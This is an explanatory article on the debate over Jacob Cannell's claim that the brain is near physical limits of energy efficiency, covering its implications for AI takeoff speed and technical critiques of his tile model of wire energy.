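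Toyoizumi, Lau and colleagues (2026) report in *Looking to the brain to improve energy efficiency of AI* that modern AI systems still use orders of magnitude more energy than brains need to learn and adapt over a lifetime. Their comparison covers whole systems, so part of the gap may come from algorithms and training methods rather than chips.

### Does a slower takeoff follow?

Cannell infers that takeoff, the passage from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond it, should be slower if the brain is near the physical limit of efficiency. If the brain were a million times less efficient than the limit, hardware that matched it could still double in efficiency about twenty times. At the pace of progress when he wrote, those doublings would take about two decades, but AI that designed its own chips might achieve them much sooner, which would be a hard takeoff. If the brain is within a factor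 of ten of the limit, only three or four doublings remain.

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, objected in the comments on *Brain Efficiency* that even if Cannell is right about the brain, better chips would contribute little to a hard takeoff. In his view, a hard takeoff would last days, weeks or at most months, which is less time than it takes to design and manufacture a new generation of chips. He expects any rapid gains to come from better code, more or better training, or running the system on more existing chips, none of which requires chips that use less energy per operation.

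Others questioned whether energy per operation matters much. A commenter called Vaniver compared brains to birds, which fly very efficiently for the calories they use. Aeroplanes are less efficient, but they are much faster and fuel is cheap. Similarly, the brain evolved when food was scarce, whereas a person can now run a 200-watt GPU at home for almost nothing. It is also easy to add a second GPU to a computer, while adding a second brain to a body is practically impossible.

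Cannell replied with an estimate of what human-level AI would cost to run. A GPU of 2021 had roughly enough computing power for a brain-sized network but less than a thousandth of the memory, so holding one network would take about 1,000 GPUs. Reading all its connection strengths from memory 100 times a second would use about 300 kilowatts, because each bit has to travel some 3 centimetres. Running about 1,000 copies of the network at once would divide that power among them. The whole machine would use about a megawatt, or 1 kilowatt per copy, which he priced at $2,000 a year for power and cooling. Renting the hardware would cost between $5,000 and $20,000 per copy.

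Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI progress, replied that $2,000 a year is very little for a machine that can do a person's intellectual work. Cannell largely conceded this, agreeing that energy is probably not a "taut constraint" on the cost of early human-level AI. But he argued that energy limits how much AI can run in total, because the world's power supply could not support much more artificial computation than all human brains now perform.

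Power supply limits how many AI agents can run, but the limit is high. A billion agents at 1 kilowatt each would need a terawatt, more than a quarter of the electricity the world generates, but a single large power station of 1 gigawatt could run a million of them. In the comments on *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom*, the user habryka made a similar point, that an AI could simply build a brain the size of a factory. World power supply would limit the later stages of such an expansion, but by then AI could already have far outgrown any human institution.

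Cannell's better reply to the idea of adding more chips is that, on GPUs, extra chips provide more copies of a mind rather than a faster one, because moving data to and from memory uses up the chips' speed advantage. A faster mind would need hardware that stores each connection where it is used, as the brain does. But his own figures suggest that such hardware would be affordable to run. He calculates that a brain-like machine at the energy limit would use 10 kilowatts if it ran a thousand times faster than the brain, or about $20,000 of electricity a year at the price he used for GPUs. So even if the brain is near-optimal, machines could still think a thousand times faster than people, once someone can build them.

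It is uncertain how much computation a strongly superhuman system would need. A commenter on *Foom & Doom 1*, which Byrnes published in 2025, estimates from the Go program AlphaZero that going from a skilled human level to a strongly superhuman one took 30 to 300 times more computation. If general ability behaved like Go and the power needed to run a system rose in proportion, one such system would use 30 to 300 kilowatts. The same commenter expects smaller returns in practice, with each tenfold increase in computation adding about 1.2 standard deviations of human ability. At that rate, the same improvement would take nearly 40,000 times more computation and the system would use about 40 megawatts, though a large company could pay for either system.

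The inference also needs a premise about software. In *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom*, Cannell writes that there is little room for self-improvement only if the brain's hardware and software are both efficient. *Brain Efficiency*, the earlier post, largely leaves software aside. In the later post, Cannell holds that intelligence comes from a simple, general learning method and a great deal of computation, so there are few clever shortcuts left to find.

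Cannell holds that human brains are scaled-up primate brains, and that about ten times more computation over a lifetime of learning was enough to produce language and everything that followed from it. A commenter on *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2* (2023) asked why the efficiency argument would not also have ruled out the human lead over chimpanzees. Cannell regards language as a one-time transition that no further increase in scale would repeat. He may be right, but the energy argument doesn't support that claim, and an AI company can buy ten times more computation.

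The scenario Cannell rejects is also narrower than the phrase "slower takeoff" suggests. *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2* defines it as a jump from the ability of one human to that of a whole civilisation within days or hours. Another comment on that post predicts a gain of about two orders of magnitude over 6 to 12 months, mostly from software, before the need for new hardware slows progress. This is too slow to be the scenario Cannell rejects, and the brain being at the limit of energy efficiency would not prevent it.

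## Is there a minimum energy cost for each length of wire?

Cannell's figure of about 1 watt for the brain's wiring depends on the tile model, in which a signal uses one bit energy for every nanometre it travels. Several LessWrong users disputed this in 2023. Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, who found the argument impressive but could not judge it himself, offered a prize for technical checks in *$250 prize for checking Jake Cannell's Brain Efficiency* (2023). Some objections concern what Cannell meant by a limit, but the more damaging ones concern whether the tile model describes wires at all.

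### Moving a bit and erasing it

The Landauer limit applies to erasing information, and moving information does not erase it. *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation* (DaemonicSigil, 2023) gives the example of a hard drive drifting through space, which carries its data any distance without using energy. Braking can recover the energy that set the drive moving. Thermodynamics alone therefore sets no minimum energy per millimetre of wire.

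DaemonicSigil also disputes how much energy reliability requires. An energy barrier protects a bit from noise, but a machine needs the barrier only while it needs the bit. It can lower the barrier before erasing the bit, when a random flip no longer matters, and recover most of the energy. DaemonicSigil later simulated such a procedure, which erased a bit with an error rate of 10⁻¹⁵ for about 0.8 kT, or 0.02 eV. Forcing the bit over a standing barrier took about 20 kT. Michael Frank, a specialist in reversible computing whose work both sides had cited, commented that these procedures generally take more time and that most analyses leave out the energy needed to run the controls, which can be substantial. The saving is possible in principle, but nobody in the debate pointed to a practical machine that achieves it.

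The same post challenges Cannell's estimate for synapses. Two 8-bit numbers contain 16 bits, so a digital machine that multiplies them and then discards both needs at most 16 × 0.02 = 0.32 eV. Cannell's analog multiplication needs about 6,000 eV, nearly 20,000 times more. However, the lower figure is for a reversible multiplier, which erases nothing along the way. An ordinary digital multiplier forms 64 one-bit products and adds them up, discarding information at almost every step.

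Cannell replied that the figure ignores the energy needed for a reliable bit and the wiring inside a real multiplier. In the prize thread, he estimated that a digital circuit would need 10,000 to 100,000 transistors or more to do everything a synapse does, including storing and updating its strength. At 1 eV per transistor, and about ten times that for wiring, such a circuit would use more energy than his analog synapse.

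His general defence was that he had meant only conventional, irreversible computers, as *Brain Efficiency* does state. But he accepted that elsewhere he had sometimes left out that qualifier and should have written "limits for conventional computation".

The omission matters because a claim based on thermodynamics sounds almost proven. Whether engineers can make superconducting wiring practical is a much more open question, and a future invention could change the answer. In *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom*, Cannell used the unqualified claim to accuse Yudkowsky of misunderstanding the Landauer limit. But the two had used different standards. The brain could use a million times the thermodynamic minimum and still use only ten times as much energy as the best conventional machine needs. Cannell answered that Yudkowsky's point about ion pumping would be irrelevant if Yudkowsky had reversible machines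 in mind. That doesn't settle the dispute, because the pumping could be an example of the waste that a better machine would avoid.

### A cable that beats the tile model

The claim covers only conventional machines, which rules out hypothetical computers as counterexamples, but measurements of ordinary wires could still refute it. Cannell said in the prize thread that he would change his mind if someone found a conventional room-temperature wire measured to use less than 2 × 10⁻²¹ joules per bit per nanometre. This equals 2 femtojoules per bit per millimetre, somewhat below the 10 to 100 femtojoules that the tile model predicts for chips.

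The user spxtr, a nanoelectronics physicist, answered with a calculation for 100 metres of commercial coaxial cable, which has a central conductor inside a metal tube.

1. Someone feeds 1 watt of signal into the cable at 5 gigahertz. The manufacturer's figure for the loss is 10.9 decibels, so about 0.08 watts comes out and 0.92 watts heats the cable. (spxtr wrote 0.906 watts, a small slip that hardly affects the result.)
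2. The most information the cable can carry follows from the Shannon–Hartley theorem, C = B log₂(1 + S/N), where B is the bandwidth, S the power received and N the power of the noise. With a bandwidth of 5 gigahertz and thermal noise at 370 kelvin, S is about 3 billion times N. The logarithm is then about 32, and the capacity about 160 billion bits per second.
3. Dividing 0.92 watts by 160 billion bits per second and by 100,000 millimetres gives about 0.06 femtojoules per bit per millimetre.

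This is around 170 times less than the lower end of Cannell's range. The example doesn't depend on reaching the Shannon capacity, which real equipment does not do. With an input of only 1 milliwatt and a rate of 10 billion bits per second, the received signal is still 3 million times stronger than the thermal noise, and the loss in the cable drops to about 0.001 femtojoules per bit per millimetre.

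Cannell countered that actual cable links use 1 to 5 femtojoules per bit per millimetre. As spxtr pointed out, those figures include the powered electronics at each end, and some are only upper limits from a specification sheet. They therefore don't measure the energy lost in the wire itself, which the tile model is supposed to predict.

Cannell's other reply is stronger. He said he was writing about interconnect, not every possible way to send a signal through a wire. The cable in the example is almost 3 centimetres thick, too thick to fit in a chip or a brain. The calculation disproves a general minimum for conventional wires, but a separate argument is needed to show that very thin wires have no such minimum.

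### Why chips use so much energy in their wires

Steven Byrnes, who has a doctorate in physics, gave that argument in the thread and then in *My side of an argument with Jacob Cannell about chip interconnect losses* (2023). A wire in a chip represents a bit by its voltage, which is near zero for one value and around 500 millivolts for the other. The wire and the metal around it act as a capacitor, so changing the wire's voltage means adding or removing charge. This uses about ½CV² of energy per bit, where C is the capacitance and V the voltage.

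Byrnes assumes a capacitance of 10ε₀ per unit length, where ε₀ is a physical constant equal to 8.85 × 10⁻¹² farads per metre. At 500 millivolts,

½ × (8.85 × 10⁻¹¹ F/m) × (0.5 V)² ≈ 1.1 × 10⁻¹¹ J/m

or 11 femtojoules per bit per millimetre. A commenter found a measured capacitance for one generation of Intel chips that is about 1.7 times higher, which raises the result to 19 femtojoules. At 700 millivolts it would be 37, close to the 40.4 femtojoules of the chip design that Cannell had cited. The textbook formula thus matches real chips at least as well as the tile model does.

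It also explains why Cannell's figure came out right. At 500 millivolts, Byrnes's wire holds about one extra electron for every 3.6 nanometres of its length. Cannell pictured one electron per nanometre, at up to 1 volt, which is not far from this. But the agreement holds only near that voltage. At 5 millivolts, a hundredth of the voltage, the same wire would hold a hundredth of the charge and so use one ten-thousandth of the energy.

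Chips use the higher voltage because of their transistors. A transistor blocks current with an energy barrier, which the voltage on the wire raises or lowers. Heat gives some electrons enough energy to cross anyway, so for the transistor to switch reliably, the barrier has to change by about 20 kT per electron, which takes roughly 500 millivolts. Electrical noise on the wire is only about 0.035 millivolts, so a signal of 0.7 millivolts would stand out just as clearly. Engineers run the wires at the transistors' voltage too, because this is by far the easiest way to build a chip. This makes the wire's voltage about 700 times higher than necessary and the energy about half a million times higher, which Byrnes rounds to a million.

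The factor of a million is a best case, because Byrnes allows that each bit might need up to 20 kT, or about 0.5 eV, however short the wire is. By his formula, a millimetre of wire at 500 millivolts uses about 70,000 eV per bit, so the largest possible saving would be a factor of 140,000. For a wire a hundredth of a millimetre long, it would be about 1,400. These savings are still far larger than the tile model allows, but the full factor applies only to wires several millimetres long.

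Byrnes credits the idea to Eli Yablonovitch, an engineer at Berkeley whose research centre received $50 million over ten years from the US National Science Foundation to work on low-energy electronics. One approach is to put a tiny voltage converter in front of each transistor. The converter could be a stack of piezoelectric blocks, which turn voltage into mechanical strain and back, although an IBM group that tried this seems to have given up. Layers of ferroelectric material might also amplify the voltage.

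The alternative is to replace the transistor with a switch that responds to about a millivolt. A moving mechanical contact can carry the charge of hundreds of electrons, so a small voltage pushes it hard enough to overcome thermal noise. However, these contacts tend to stick and wear out. Transistors based on quantum tunnelling had not clearly beaten the usual voltage limit, and magnetic switches did not separate "on" from "off" sharply enough.

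None of these was ready for commercial chips when Byrnes wrote in 2023, and he was "not particularly holding [his] breath". He also agreed with Cannell that optical and superconducting links were unlikely to replace most of the wiring on a chip. The two therefore disagreed less about the prospects for chips over the next several years than about the physics.

### Is a wire one bit or a million?

During the thread, Byrnes gave an example that isolates the disagreement. A thin wire runs inside a grounded metal tube ten times as wide, with a vacuum between them, and the sender sets the wire to plus or minus 10 millivolts. Charging a millimetre of it takes 0.0012 femtojoules, some 60,000 times less than the 81 femtojoules Cannell had calculated. The wire's thickness doesn't affect this energy as long as the ratio of the two diameters stays the same, so the result holds even for a wire 1 nanometre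 across, provided that it conducts normally. A thinner wire takes longer to charge because it has more resistance.

Cannell objected that a reliable bit needs about 1 eV whatever the voltage, so at 10 millivolts it would take about 100 electrons. A millimetre of Byrnes's wire would hold about 1,500 extra electrons and store 7.5 eV. That is enough to meet Cannell's requirement for a single bit, but Cannell applies it again at every nanometre.

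To justify this, he imagined cutting the wire in half. The first half has to send the bit to the second, so each half needs 1 eV. Cutting the halves again doubles the total, and so on down to the size of a tile. He added that a tile that copies a bit also cleans it up by erasing whatever was there before. He argued that if tiles only passed the bit along, noise would build up at every step and soon destroy it.

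Byrnes answered that the parts of a wire do not store separate bits. A chip takes about 0.1 nanoseconds to change a wire's voltage, and in that time a signal near the speed of light travels about 3 centimetres, so the voltage in a wire a tenth of a millimetre long changes everywhere almost at once. Copying a bit produces heat because the old and new bits could start out different and must end up equal, which leaves fewer possible states. Neighbouring parts of the wire never hold different values, so no information is erased. If noise did build up as Cannell described, it should appear in the standard formulas for electrical noise, which engineers have used and tested for decades.

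This seems right for metal wires. The circuit at one end holds the whole wire at a chosen voltage, so it needs to overcome the noise only once. In an axon, however, ion channels along its length regenerate the impulse. The tile picture therefore fits axons better, but it doesn't explain why regeneration should use one bit energy per nanometre.

### Where the tile model came from

Cannell had adapted his model mainly from the work of the engineers Ralph Cavin and Victor Zhirnov, and he repeatedly asked his critics whether they thought those papers were wrong. A commenter on Byrnes's post who went through the papers said they are sound but are about a different question.

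Cavin and Zhirnov considered a processor whose switches are as small and as tightly packed as possible. Each switch must pass its output to about four others, and the wire that reaches all four covers several tiles. An electron could be anywhere along this wire, so a single electron would often fail to register at a given input. They calculated how many electrons the wire needs for each input to have a better than even chance of detecting one. The energy was about one switching energy per tile of wire, which they used as a convenient approximation.

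According to the commenter, the cost in Cavin and Zhirnov's calculation comes from copying one bit to several inputs in an extremely dense device, but Cannell read it as the cost of carrying a bit over a distance. The commenter adds that Cavin and Zhirnov use the same capacitor formula as Byrnes for longer wires. If the commenter is right, Cannell's main source for the tile model supports his critics on the wires that matter most for energy.

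### Cannell's fallback

In a comment on Byrnes's post, Cannell called his own use of the word "fundamental" regrettable. He agreed that a wire can use much less energy if it represents each bit with something larger than a single electron. He suggested that a carbon nanotube might carry bits for 0.1 femtojoules per millimetre, a hundredth of his earlier minimum, though much more slowly than copper.

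He still defended a trade-off between size, speed and energy, in which a device can improve on one only by doing worse on another. His evidence was that biology and engineering had arrived at similar figures. He put the thinnest axons at about 100 femtojoules per bit per millimetre, and compared Merkle's figure of about 5 for insulated axons to those for copper wires in chips and coaxial cables. Since evolution and engineers worked independently and with different materials, he thought the agreement was unlikely to be a coincidence.

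Such a trade-off surely exists, but the agreement is weak evidence that brains and chips have reached its limit. The formula for the energy of a capacitor, ½CV², offers a simpler explanation. A cell membrane has a capacitance of about 1 microfarad per square centimetre, and an impulse changes its voltage by about 0.1 volts. For an axon 0.3 micrometres thick, the average in mouse cortex, the formula gives about 47 femtojoules per millimetre, before any losses in the ion pumps. Axons and chips both charge a capacitor to a voltage several times the thermal noise on a single electron, because ion channels and transistors need such a voltage to switch reliably. They could share this requirement and both be far from the best possible wire. Cannell's argument would be more convincing if he had calculated the lowest energy for a given thickness and speed and shown that real wires come close to it.

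Gietelink Oldenziel announced the results in *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony* (2023). Byrnes, DaemonicSigil, spxtr and Ege Erdil, who had suggested testing the model on a cable, each received $150, partly from Cannell. The prizes were for new and substantial technical arguments, whether or not they were correct. Gietelink Oldenziel had started out on Cannell's side and once gave a talk on his view, but he wrote that he had become much more sceptical and that the tile model "seems likely invalid". He called himself a layman, so his opinion is weak evidence about the physics. He still found many of Cannell's points about design trade-offs sensible.

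### What the cortex spends on communication

Wire can still account for much of the brain's energy use even though the tile model fails. In *Communication consumes 35 times more energy than computation in the human cortex*, William Levy and Victoria Calvert (2021) divided the energy that cortical cells use between communication and computation. They estimated that communication, which included impulses and the release of chemical signals at synapses, uses 3.5 watts. Computation, the work a neuron does to combine its inputs, uses only 0.1 watts. This supports Cannell's view that a brain uses far more energy to move information than to process it.

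They also found that a neuron's computation is about 10⁸ times less efficient than the physical optimum. This gap is even larger than Yudkowsky's estimate for the whole brain, but it does not directly contradict Cannell's narrower claim about conventional machines. It also applies only to the 0.1 watts spent on computation. The same comparison for the 3.5 watts spent on communication would require the minimum energy for sending a signal along an axon of a given thickness and speed, which the tile model does not provide.
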